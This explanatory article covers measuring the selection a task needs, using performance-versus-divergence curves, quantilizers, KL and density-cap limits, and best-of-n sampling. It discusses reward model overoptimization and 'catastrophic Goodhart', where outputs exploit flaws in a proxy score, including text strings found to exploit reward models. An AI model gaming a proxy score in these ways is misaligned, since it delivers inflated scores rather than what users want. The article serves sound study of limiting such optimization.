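# Estimating how many bits of selection a task needs from performance-versus-divergence curves

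## What does it mean for a task to need bits of selection?

An AI system's results often improve when someone generates many outputs and keeps a good one. For example, a language model might write a mediocre letter on most attempts but an excellent one on one attempt in a hundred. A user who asks for several hundred drafts and picks well will probably get an excellent letter. The model stays the same, so the improvement comes entirely from selection. Information theory measures selection in bits, so we can ask how many bits a task needs. The answer matters for safety because selecting for rare excellent outputs can also bring out rare harmful ones. Designers who know how much selection a task needs can compare it with the amount they are willing to risk.

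The *base distribution* gives the probability of each possible draft before selection, and designers trust it to cause harm only rarely. Selecting a draft requires a measurable standard, the *proxy score*, such as a readability formula or the user's quick impression. The proxy score only approximates *true performance*, which is what the user wants, for instance a letter that persuades its reader to agree to a meeting. *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes the same gap at OpenAI. Judging whether an answer is helpful or accurate requires careful checking by people, so OpenAI trains a second model, a reward model, to predict their preferences and uses its predictions as the proxy score. The simplest way to select is *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n outputs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

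Nobody knows how to write down a trustworthy base distribution. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn suggests training a language model on human text and prompting it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. But he concedes that the model may instead write as someone who only believes himself to be good.

### Optimization power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way of counting in bits how far an outcome departs from chance. Rank all possible outcomes from worst to best and take the one that a process achieved. Then add up the probability, in the absence of any optimizing, of every outcome that ranks equal or higher. The optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

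optimization power of x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

A one-in-a-million result has about 20 bits of selection, and a one-in-a-trillion result has about 40. Each further bit halves the probability (Altair, 2023, *Draft: Introduction to optimization*). If a model writes one of eight letters with equal probability, the best letter has 3 bits, the second best has 2 because two of the eight letters are at least as good, and the worst has 0.

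Bits of selection measure how rare a result is under the base distribution, not how much effort it takes to find. Best-of-n sampling needs on the order of a million drafts to reach a 20-bit letter, while a skilled writer might produce one at the first attempt. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the formula doesn't include the number of trials. Yudkowsky, answering a related point, treated effort as a separate quantity.

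The formula also uses only the ranking, so the result doesn't depend on how much better the best letter is than the second best. Attempts to include the size of the gain in the measure have had problems. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) considers a measure based on the fraction of expected utility, counted from the worst outcome upwards, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Adding an outcome with zero probability and enormous negative utility can make the measured optimization arbitrarily low, even though nothing in the world has changed. It is simpler to use bits only for the amount of selection and record performance separately.

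The formula is also hard to use for judging a selection method, because it rates a single outcome and a method yields different outcomes on different runs. Someone who picks one of the eight letters at random, with no selection, gets an average optimization power of 1.09 bits. A measure of selection should give zero here, so it has to compare the whole distribution of outcomes before selection with the whole distribution after it.

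### The density cap and KL divergence

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the *quantilizer* in 2015. It ranks the outputs of the base distribution by proxy score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, so q sets how strongly it selects. If the base distribution weights actions by how likely a human is to take them, the quantilizer is a compromise between a human and a maximizer, according to MIRI's announcement, *New paper: "Quantilizers"*.

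*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines the quantilizer exactly. Each output above the threshold gets its base probability divided by q, each output below it gets probability zero, and an output that straddles the threshold gets the remaining probability. At q = 1 the quantilizer reproduces the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it ends up choosing the highest-scoring output that the base distribution can produce.

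Drawing from the top fraction q of outputs therefore makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as before. A selection method's *density cap* is the largest factor by which it raises any output's probability, and the base-2 logarithm of that factor is the cap in bits. The cap is 3.3 bits for drawing from the top tenth and 6.6 bits for drawing from the top hundredth.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) averages where the density cap takes a maximum. Write B(x) for the probability of output x under the base distribution and S(x) for its probability after selection. Then

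KL divergence = Σ S(x) · log₂ [S(x) / B(x)]

where the sum runs over all outputs. With natural logarithms the same formula gives nats, the unit in most machine-learning papers; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The two measures can disagree even with four possible outputs. In the table below, A is the worst letter and D the best, and the base distribution gives each a probability of one quarter.

| | Base distribution | Draw from the top half | Gentler reweighting |
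|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Letter B | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Letter C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Letter D | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Density cap | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| KL divergence | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.25 bits |

Both methods make letter D twice as likely, so both have a cap of 1 bit. Under the gentler reweighting, D contributes ½ × 1 bit to the KL divergence, C contributes nothing, and A and B, now half as likely, contribute −⅛ bit each. The total is ¼ bit.

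KL divergence can never exceed the cap, because an average of logarithms cannot exceed the largest of them. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, place both measures in one family, the Rényi divergences, with KL divergence at order 1 and the logarithm of the maximum ratio at order infinity. They show that the divergence never falls as the order rises. The two measures are equal when every output that remains possible has become more likely by the same factor. This happens when someone draws until an output lands in a chosen subset, and OpenAI's post gives the KL divergence in that case as the negative logarithm of the subset's probability. For a quantilizer whose threshold falls cleanly between outputs, that is log₂(1/q), the same as its cap. It is also the optimization power, in Yudkowsky's sense, of the worst output that the quantilizer accepts.

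### Why a density cap limits harm

Call the probability of a harmful output under the base distribution the *base harm rate*. If no output becomes more than 2^b times likelier, then

probability of harm after selection = sum of S(x) over the harmful outputs
≤ sum of 2^b · B(x) over the harmful outputs = 2^b × base harm rate

We can apply the argument without knowing which outputs are harmful or why they score well. Suppose that the base distribution produces a harmful output once in 1,000,000 draws and that the designers tolerate one in 100,000. They can then allow selection to multiply the harm rate by at most 10, which corresponds to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. This is the *selection budget*, the most selection for which the bound on harm stays within the designers' tolerance. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth uses exactly this budget.

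The bound describes the worst case. The harm rate rises tenfold only if every harmful output ranks in the top tenth by proxy score, and it does not rise at all if harmful outputs rank no higher than harmless ones. Designers who cannot tell which case applies have to plan for the tenfold rise.

Taylor proved the corresponding result for costs of varying size. As MIRI reports it, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and the expected cost of relying on a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times as high. No other method with the same cap offers a better guarantee. Carey makes the conditions explicit. If the part of true performance that the score leaves out is never positive and averages no worse than −k under the base distribution, then it averages no worse than −k/q under a q-quantilizer. A limit on KL divergence gives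 no such simple multiple, because KL divergence is an average and can stay small even when one rare output becomes far more likely.

### Reading the requirement off a curve

The budget covers one side of the comparison. For the other, designers need to know what selection buys, and a *performance-divergence curve* shows it: performance on the vertical axis, and on the horizontal axis the divergence from the base distribution that was necessary to reach it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves for language models. They selected by the scores of small reward models and tracked the score of a much larger one, the gold reward, which stood in for human judgement. They also suggest viewing KL divergence as "a resource to be spent". Their curves show how much performance each amount of divergence buys. Anyone who starts from a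 required level of performance can read the same curve in the other direction and find the price:

1. State the required level of true performance.
2. Measure the curve by selecting at several strengths and recording true performance and divergence at each.
3. Read off the *required bits*, the smallest amount of selection at which the curve reaches the required level.
4. Compare the required bits with the selection budget, in the same measure.

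For example, a model might write eight letters equally often, apart from one harmful draft in a million, which is too rare to affect the averages. Careful readers would grade the letters from 1 to 8, and the task requires an average grade of 7. The table gives the curve for quantile selection under two proxy scores. One ranks the letters as the readers would. The other uses the same order but moves the grade-2 letter to the top, perhaps because that letter uses a lot of impressive vocabulary.

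| Letters kept | Density cap in bits | Average grade, accurate score | Average grade, flawed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Top 4 | 1 | 6.5 | 5.75 |
| Top 3 | 1.42 | 7.0 | 5.67 |
| Top 2 | 2 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Top 1 | 3 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

With the accurate score, the task needs 1.42 bits, well within the budget of 3.3. With the flawed score, no amount of selection is enough. The average grade peaks at 5.75 after one bit and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, a pattern known as *overoptimization*. The budget doesn't prevent this, since 3 bits of selection by the flawed score would stay within the limit on harm and still produce the grade-2 letter every time.

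The fourth step requires the same measure on both sides because the density cap and KL divergence can differ widely. A budget of 3.3 bits from the harm bound applies to the density cap. A method that needs 3 bits of KL divergence could still exceed that budget by making some outputs hundreds of times more likely.

The number of bits a task needs must also be stated for a particular selection method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself towards higher scores, used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a comparable effect, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which adds divergence without improving performance. A small, well-aimed change could also alter its behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

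### Whose bits they are

The number of bits a task needs depends on the base distribution and the score. The two columns of grades above differ only in the score. The base distribution can matter even more. A program that strikes 27 keys at random has about one chance in 2^95 of typing a given phrase of twenty characters, so the phrase needs 95 bits of selection. If a language model writes the phrase in one draft out of a thousand, the phrase needs only about 10 bits. Yudkowsky similarly observed that people rate a solution against what would come to them without effort, so they give an obvious answer little credit even where random search would almost never find it. Altair adds that no single choice of starting probabilities is always right, and that the more an observer assumes about a system, the less surprising its results become.

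The same task needs fewer bits of selection when the base distribution is better. Replace the model in the letter example with one that writes only the letters graded 5 to 8, each equally often. Its average is 6.5 before any selection, and keeping the top three of its four letters raises the average to 7. The requirement falls from 1.42 bits to 0.42. Gao and colleagues found something similar when they compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one performed better overall and gained less from selection. A higher starting point leaves less to gain through selection, but if each bit also adds less, a very demanding target may not need fewer bits.

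Changing the base distribution can also change the budget. Jermyn's example is a prompt that asks for the work of an "extremely capable" person instead of a good one. The model then produces stronger work without any selection, but a bad outcome also becomes more likely, for instance because the model may now write as a biologist whose inventions have dangerous side effects. If the base harm rate doubles, the budget shrinks by one bit, so the new prompt leaves more room for selection only if it lowers the requirement by more than one bit.

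## What is the least divergence that buys a given gain?

The best possible curve gives the smallest divergence at which any method could reach each level of performance. Designers need it to judge whether another method could have reached the same performance with less selection, which a measured curve doesn't show. They can calculate it exactly if they know how scores vary under the base distribution. The curve depends on the measure of divergence, because the method that uses the least KL divergence is not the one that needs the lowest density cap.

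### Exponential tilting

Suppose the eight letters from the earlier example, graded 1 to 8 and written equally often, must now average 7. Keeping only the top three letters achieves this with 1.42 bits, measured by either KL divergence or the density cap. A gentler method keeps all eight letters but makes each one 1.97 times as likely as the letter a grade below it. The best letter then appears 49% of the time, the second best 25% and the worst 0.4%. The average is still 7, but the KL divergence is only 1.01 bits. The density cap is higher, at 1.98 bits, because the best letter is now 3.9 times as likely as before.

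This method is *exponential tilting*. It multiplies the probability of an output by the same factor for every extra point of score. Write s(x) for the score of output x and λ for the strength of selection. Then

S_λ(x) = B(x) · e^(λ·s(x)) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) is the average of e^(λ·s) under the base distribution, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call Z the moment generating function of the score. At λ = 0 tilting reproduces the base distribution, and as λ grows the probability moves towards the highest scores.

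No other method reaches the same average score with less KL divergence. The proof uses natural logarithms, so the results are in nats.

1. Take any distribution S with average score m, and work out its KL divergence from the tilted distribution S_λ. Substituting the formula for S_λ gives KL(S‖S_λ) = KL(S‖B) − λm + log Z(λ).
2. KL divergence is never negative, so KL(S‖B) ≥ λm − log Z(λ). This holds for every method and every λ.
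3. KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions. If λ is such that the tilted distribution itself has average score m, tilting meets the bound exactly and every other method with that average uses more.

The least KL divergence for a target average m is therefore the largest value that the bound takes:

least KL(m) = maximum over λ of [λm − log Z(λ)]

The right-hand side is the convex conjugate of log Z. For each λ, the expression in brackets is a straight line in m with slope λ, and the best possible curve follows whichever line is highest. The slope of the curve is the rate at which divergence must increase as the average rises, and it is steeper for higher targets. In the letter example, λ is 0.68 at an average of 7, so raising the average slightly further requires additional divergence at a rate of 0.68 nats, or about one bit, per grade.

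*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same solution for a language model under a fixed KL limit. Engineers more often maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) states the solution to that problem, which is tilting with λ = 1/β. Setting β therefore selects a point on the curve.

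### Normally distributed scores

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then log Z(λ) = λμ + λ²σ²/2. The maximum in the conjugate formula falls at λ = (m − μ)/σ², which gives

least KL = (m − μ)² / (2σ²), or equivalently gain = σ · √(2 · KL)

Tilting a bell curve moves it upwards without changing its width. The gain is the standard deviation times the square root of twice the KL divergence in nats, so doubling the gain requires four times the divergence.

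Suppose that scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a task needs an average of +2. Tilting reaches that average with a divergence of 2 nats, or 2.9 bits. An average of +1 would take half a nat, and an average of +4 would take 8 nats.

The proof doesn't depend on what the score measures, so it also applies to true performance. Suppose the proxy score and true performance are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7. Tilting by the proxy score then raises true performance by only 0.7 standard deviations for each standard deviation it adds to the proxy score. To raise true performance by 2 standard deviations, selection has to raise the proxy score by 2/0.7, which takes 2/0.7², or about 4.1 nats. This is about twice the 2 nats needed with a perfect score. The calculation assumes the proxy score stays equally informative at every level. The curves that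 Gao and colleagues fitted to language models eventually turn downwards, which a joint normal distribution cannot reproduce.

### Bounded and heavy-tailed scores

Few real scores are exactly normal, but the square-root law still holds as an upper limit when extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution. A score is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if the logarithm of its centered moment generating function at λ is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. Under this assumption, *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) bounds the gain by KL/λ + σ²λ/2 for any positive λ. The bound is tightest at λ = √(2 · KL/σ²), where it equals σ√(2 · KL), as in the normal case.

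Every bounded score is sub-Gaussian, with σ at most half of its range. A reward between 0 and 1 can therefore gain no more than √(KL/2), and a gain of 0.25 requires a divergence of at least 0.125 nats. Gains also stop once a bounded score reaches its maximum, as in the letter example, where 3 bits of selection produce the best letter every time.

A given gain takes less divergence when the scores have a thicker upper tail. If the probability of a score above x is e^(−x), the standard deviation is 1 and the conjugate formula gives a minimum of g − log(1 + g) nats for a gain of g. A gain of 2 then takes 0.9 nats, compared with 2 for a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, and a gain of 4 takes 2.4 nats, compared with 8. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) suggests using a base model whose rewards have somewhat thicker tails, which adds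 a term proportional to the KL divergence to the square-root ceiling. That would help only if true performance has the thick tail, because if the tail comes from errors in the proxy score, the extra gains are errors too.

When the score distribution has a tail thicker than exponential, Z(λ) is infinite for every positive λ, so tilting no longer works. Zhang and colleagues state that any KL limit, however small, then allows an arbitrarily large average score. For example, suppose the probability of a score above x is e^(−√x), which makes the average 2.

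- Draw from the base distribution 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise from its top e^(−100), where every score exceeds 10,000. The KL divergence is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 nats, and the average rises to about 12 or more.
- Draw from the top e^(−1000) once in 10,000 times instead. The KL divergence is still at most 0.1 nats, but scores there exceed 1,000,000 and the average rises to at least 102.

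When true performance doesn't rise along with the proxy score, researchers call the result *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it. It is less clear how often this threatens real systems. Zhang and colleagues observed that common open-source reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails for their experiments by distorting the rewards or searching for strings of text that exploit the reward model.

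### Quantile selection under a density cap

Designers who limit the density cap instead need a different method, quantile selection. If no output may become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution B, each output x can have probability at most B(x)/q. The best method raises the highest-scoring output to its limit, then the next highest, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. The raised outputs make up the top fraction q of the base distribution. Any other distribution within the cap gives some probability to a lower-scoring output while a higher-scoring one is still below its limit, so moving that probability to the higher-scoring output would improve the average score.

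With standard normal scores, the outputs above a threshold t have an average score of φ(t)/q, where φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t and q is the share of outputs above it. An average of +2 requires a threshold of 1.57, which keeps the top 5.8%. These outputs become 17.2 times as likely, so the task needs 4.1 bits in both measures.

| Target average, in standard deviations | Least KL divergence (tilting) | Least density cap (quantile selection) | Share of outputs kept by quantile selection |
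|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.72 bits | 1.39 bits | 38% |
| +2 | 2.89 bits | 4.11 bits | 5.8% |
| +3 | 6.49 bits | 8.14 bits | 0.35% |
| +4 | 11.54 bits | 13.54 bits | 0.0084% |

Quantile selection uses more KL divergence than tilting in every row, but the difference grows slowly, from 0.7 to 2 bits. Tilting has no finite density cap in any row. To reach +2, it multiplies the probability of an output with score z by e^(2z − 2), which is 7.4 at a score of 2, about 400 at a score of 4 and about 22,000 at a score of 6. Best-of-n sampling has a finite cap, and its KL divergence at +2 is between the other two.

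A task that requires +2 exceeds the earlier budget of 3.3 bits. Tilting reaches +2 with only 2.9 bits of KL divergence, but the budget limits the density cap, and no method can reach +2 with a cap below 4.1 bits. Within the budget, designers can get an average of at most 1.75, by selecting the top tenth.

### Taylor's optimality argument

Taylor's result that no method with the same cap offers a better guarantee concerns hidden costs, meaning those that the score leaves out. If designers know only that these costs average at most k under the base distribution, they have to allow for the worst arrangement, as if an adversary had chosen it after seeing their method. In Carey's version of the proof, the adversary does best by putting all the hidden cost on the output whose probability the method has raised by the largest factor. If that output, a, has become 1/q times as likely, a cost of k/B(a)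 there averages k under the base distribution B and k/q after selection.

For example, suppose the hidden cost of the eight letters averages 0.1 grades and all of it falls on the best letter, which then has a hidden cost of 0.8. Tilting to an average grade of 7 produces the best letter 49% of the time, so the average hidden cost is 0.39. Quantile selection, which keeps the top three letters, also averages 7 but produces the best letter a third of the time, so the average hidden cost is 0.27. The guaranteed performance is therefore 6.61 under tilting and 6.73 under quantile selection.

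The general proof is that every method with a cap of 1/q has a worst-case cost of k/q, and quantile selection has the highest average score among these methods, so none of them can guarantee more than quantile selection does.

The argument can also be used to choose how far to select. The guaranteed performance is the average score minus k/q, and a smaller q increases both terms. With standard normal scores, keeping the top 5.8% gives the best guarantee when k is about 0.025 standard deviations. The worst-case cost is then 0.43, which leaves a guaranteed gain of 1.57. *When to use quantilization* considers the extremes. If all outputs score the same, selection cannot improve the score and designers should imitate the base distribution. If there is no hidden cost, they can take the highest-scoring output the base distribution can produce.

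Adding a bonus to the score for outputs that resemble the base distribution doesn't give the same protection. An agent that maximizes the combined score usually picks one fixed output. Carey finds that the worst-case cost has no limit when the possible outputs form a continuum, because each output then has a base probability of zero.

The guarantee assumes that hidden effects cannot be much better than expected. If the score can also omit benefits of up to c per output, selection may discard the outputs that carried them. Carey's extended theorem subtracts a further (1/q − 1)·c from the guarantee, or 16.2c for the top 5.8%. If hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unlimited, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. If benefits are unlimited but costs are not, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than quantile selection.

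*When to use quantilization* treats a fully general, autonomous task as a case where both are unlimited, because actions can have complex consequences far into the future. It leaves open whether narrower tasks meet Taylor's assumption. For those tasks, doing slightly better than a human demonstrator has to be enough, and the score and the demonstrations together have to convey everything important. The system also must not make rare, enormous and unseen benefits less frequent.

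### Chi-squared limits and other divergences

Designers can also limit a Rényi divergence of any order between 1 (KL divergence) and infinity (the density cap in bits). Zhang and colleagues work out the best method for any order α above 1. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring outputs, the method drops every output that scores below a threshold t and multiplies the probability of each remaining output by a factor proportional to (s − t)^(1/(α−1)), where s is the output's score. At order 2, this factor rises linearly with the score. As the order increases, the exponent approaches zero and the factor approaches the same value for all outputs above the threshold, as in quantile selection. As the order falls towards 1, the factor approaches the exponential one used in tilting.

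The *chi-squared divergence* is the average of (S/B)² under the base distribution, minus 1. The order-2 divergence is the logarithm of 1 plus this number, so limiting one also limits the other. Because the ratio is squared, a large boost to a rare output adds much more to the chi-squared divergence than to the KL divergence. In the standard normal example, the best method drops outputs with scores below 1.13 and has a chi-squared divergence of 12.5, or 3.75 bits at order 2. The table compares three ways of reaching an average of +2.

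| Method | KL divergence | Order-2 divergence | Density cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilting | 2.89 bits | 5.77 bits | no limit |
| Straight-line weights above 1.13 | 3.45 bits | 3.75 bits | no limit |
| Top 5.8% | 4.11 bits | 4.11 bits | 4.11 bits |

A chi-squared limit also bounds the average of many scores for which a KL limit gives no bound. For any score with a finite variance, the gain is at most the standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The score with tails of e^(−√x) has a finite variance, so a chi-squared limit bounds its average. A density cap does too. Keeping the top 5.8% raises the average from 2 to 15.8, whereas a KL limit of 0.1 nats put no ceiling on it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with distorted rewards and text attacks, higher-order limits reduced the inflation of extreme scores and kept the proxy score closer to the gold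 reward than KL limits did.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, cover a broader family in their work on RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. An *f-divergence* is the average, under the base distribution, of a convex function f of the ratio S/B. Choosing r·log r as the function of the ratio r gives KL divergence, and choosing (r − 1)² gives chi-squared divergence. When designers subtract a multiple of the divergence from the average score, the best method balances score against penalty at every output, so that shifting a little probability between outputs brings no improvement. Wu and colleagues express the balance as

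S(x)/B(x) = (f′)⁻¹[η · (s(x) − c)]

where η sets the strength of selection, f′ is the slope of f, and the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The slope for KL divergence grows only as the logarithm of the ratio, so the ratio grows exponentially with the score. The slope for chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to the ratio, so the ratio grows in a straight line.

This matters most for outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores for them may be badly wrong, and a KL penalty can still let a model shift toward them and exploit the errors. Wu and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2025) combined the chi-squared and KL penalties to address this, and that the combination resisted overoptimization better than KL alone. The chi-squared term limits large increases in an output's probability, while the KL term keeps every output's probability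 above zero. The KL term also satisfies a condition of Wu and colleagues' formula that chi-squared divergence alone does not meet.

Wu and colleagues contribute an algorithm that learns the reward from human comparisons as it runs. They prove that its total shortfall from the best method grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proof covers every divergence that satisfies the formula's condition, and it assumes a finite list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. The choice of divergence affects the size of the shortfall but not how fast it grows, so designers can pick one according to the harms they fear.

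### Which harms each limit guards against

Suppose that the base distribution produces a harmful output once in a million draws, that scores are standard normal, and that each limit is just high enough to allow an average score of +2. In the worst case, the harm rate could rise to 18% under the KL limit of 2 nats, 0.35% under the chi-squared limit of 12.5, and 17 in a million under the density cap of 17.2.

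How much harm a method adds depends on how the harmful outputs score. If they are the outputs that score above 4, perhaps because they exploit a flaw in the reward model, the base distribution produces one in about 31,600 draws, tilting to +2 produces one in 44, and quantile selection produces one in 1,800. If they score 2 instead, tilting makes them 7.4 times as likely, and quantile selection makes them 17.2 times as likely. Tilting boosts outputs less than quantile selection does at any score between 1.57 and 2.42. A letter that exaggerates a little to sound more persuasive might well score in that range. Designers who expect this kind of harm may prefer tilting, but they need some reason to believe that the highest-scoring outputs are safe.

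Beirami and colleagues explain that engineers also want a small KL divergence because it implies that the model has largely kept the capabilities it had before selection. KL divergence is an average, which makes it a reasonable measure for this purpose because the concern is with typical outputs.

None of these limits prevents selection from removing a rare but valuable output. If 1% of a model's answers warn the user about a danger, and selection eliminates them because they score badly, the KL divergence can be as low as 0.015 bits. *Forward KL divergence*, which averages log(B/S) over the base distribution instead, becomes infinite if selection removes any possible output entirely. But it rises very little when a rare output becomes far more common, so designers worried about both problems would have to combine it with a density cap. They would also have to give up pure quantile selection,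 which gets its gain by discarding everything below the threshold.

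## How is a curve measured with best-of-n sampling?

Designers rarely know how scores vary under a real language model's base distribution, so they cannot calculate the best possible curve and have to measure the scores that selection achieves. Best-of-n sampling works well for this because it needs no training and n almost entirely determines the divergence. With reinforcement learning, engineers have to estimate the divergence from the trained model's text. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, warn that it can be very hard to estimate accurately. In their experiments, response length varied widely without a matching change in the estimated KL divergence.

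### Estimating performance from one set of draws

The measurement has five steps:

1. Collect prompts typical of the task and draw N outputs from the base distribution for each, with N several times the largest n of interest.
2. Score every output twice, once with the proxy score and once with the gold reward.
3. For each n, estimate the average gold reward of the output that best-of-n would select, and average the results over the prompts.
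4. Convert each n to a divergence.
5. Find the smallest n at which the curve reaches the required level, and read off its bits.

For the third step, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a language model that answers questions by browsing the web, uses the same N outputs for every n. It takes every possible group of n outputs among the N, finds the output with the highest proxy score in each group, and averages the gold rewards of these winners. Running best-of-n many times and averaging the results would waste outputs, because each run uses n of them to produce one number and contributes nothing to the estimates for other values of n.

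Nobody has to list the groups. Rank the outputs by proxy score from 1 (worst) to N (best). The output with rank i wins a group exactly when the other n − 1 members all rank below it, so

estimate for best-of-n = Σ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × gold reward of output i

where the sum runs over all ranks and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the experiment it averages to the true value.

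Suppose a model writes four letters, and careful readers grade them 3, 5, 8 and 4, in order of increasing proxy score.

| n | Weights on the four letters | Estimated average grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.0 |

Four letters are enough to produce a whole curve, including a decline caused by overoptimization. But the estimate at the largest n depends on a single letter, so a real measurement needs many more draws than that n.

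The gold reward must come from a different source than the proxy score, because selection favours outputs that the proxy overrates. Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on a separate part of their data and used it to score the outputs the proxy selected. Its predictions closely matched human preferences up to n = 64. They expected it to overestimate human preference at larger n, since enough selection overoptimizes the second model too.

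### Converting n to bits

The conversion uses only the ranking of outputs, so it's the same for every task. It assumes for now that no two draws are identical or have the same score.

1. Give each output its quantile u, the share of the base distribution that scores no higher. Under the base distribution, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The best of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the selected quantile is the derivative of this, n·u^(n−1). The base density is 1, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection makes an output at quantile u more likely.
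3. The factor is largest at u = 1, where it equals n. The density cap is therefore n, or log₂ n bits.
4. KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the selected outputs, which is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n.

This gives

KL divergence of best-of-n = log n − (n − 1)/n nats

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits, while the density cap is 4 bits. Best-of-16 sampling makes the top 17% of outputs more likely and the rest less likely.

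A direct argument also shows that the cap cannot exceed n. Best-of-n can return an output only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the output's base probability. For example, if a harmful output appears once in a million draws, the chance that best-of-16 returns one is at most 16 in a million, however the proxy score ranks it.

The table also lists the win rate, which the next part of the measurement uses, and the average score when scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

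| n | KL divergence | Density cap | Highest possible win rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 bits | 1 bit | 66.7% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.92 bits | 2 bits | 80% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.65 bits | 4 bits | 94.1% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 4.58 bits | 6 bits | 98.5% | 2.34 |
| 256 | 6.56 bits | 8 bits | 99.6% | 2.83 |
| 1,024 | 8.56 bits | 10 bits | 99.9% | 3.25 |

As n grows, the gap between the KL divergence and the cap approaches 1 nat, or 1.44 bits. The earlier budget of 3.3 bits applies to the cap, so best-of-16 exceeds it even though its KL divergence is only 2.65 bits.

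### When outputs repeat

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the proxy gives 1 the higher score. More draws make the answer 1 nearly certain, but they can at most double its probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula's value grows without limit.

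The eight equally likely letters from the earlier example behave the same way. At n = 8, the formula gives 1.74 bits and the true value is 1.68. At n = 64, the formula gives 4.58 bits, but the true value is 3 bits because selection already picks the best letter. The density cap also stops at 3 bits.

The error depends on how often draws repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most

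2n(n − 1) × P(two draws from the base distribution are identical)

in nats. If no output has a probability above δ, two draws match with probability at most δ, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is much smaller than 1. For n = 16, an error below 0.01 nats is guaranteed if no output is likelier than about one in 48,000. Long answers usually meet this condition and short factual ones often don't. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 model for the capital of France, the formula was already well above the true divergence at around 20 draws.

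They propose an estimator for such cases. After each run of best-of-n, look up the probability ε that the base model gives to the selected output, and calculate

d(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] / ε)

The estimate is the average of d(ε) over many runs. The calculation assumes that the selected output is the best possible one. The first term accounts for the chance that this output doesn't appear among the n draws, and the second for the chance that it does. When ε is tiny, d(ε) is close to the original formula. When the output is almost certain to appear, d(ε) is close to log(1/ε), which gives the correct 3 bits for the eight letters at n = 64.

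The estimate never exceeds the original formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that on average it never falls below the true divergence either. They haven't proved this, but tens of thousands of randomly generated cases supported it. Results can vary a lot between runs if a rare, high-scoring output turns up in only some of them.

Designers who use the uncorrected formula overestimate the KL divergence, and so overestimate how many bits a task needs. This error is on the safe side, but it could lead them to reject a task that is within their budget.

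### How close best-of-n comes to the best curve

The *win rate* is the probability that a selected output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base distribution, with ties counting as half. Best-of-n uses n draws, and the fresh draw makes n + 1. Without ties, each is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound. Repeated outputs cause ties, which lower the win rate. For the two-answer model, it never exceeds 75%.

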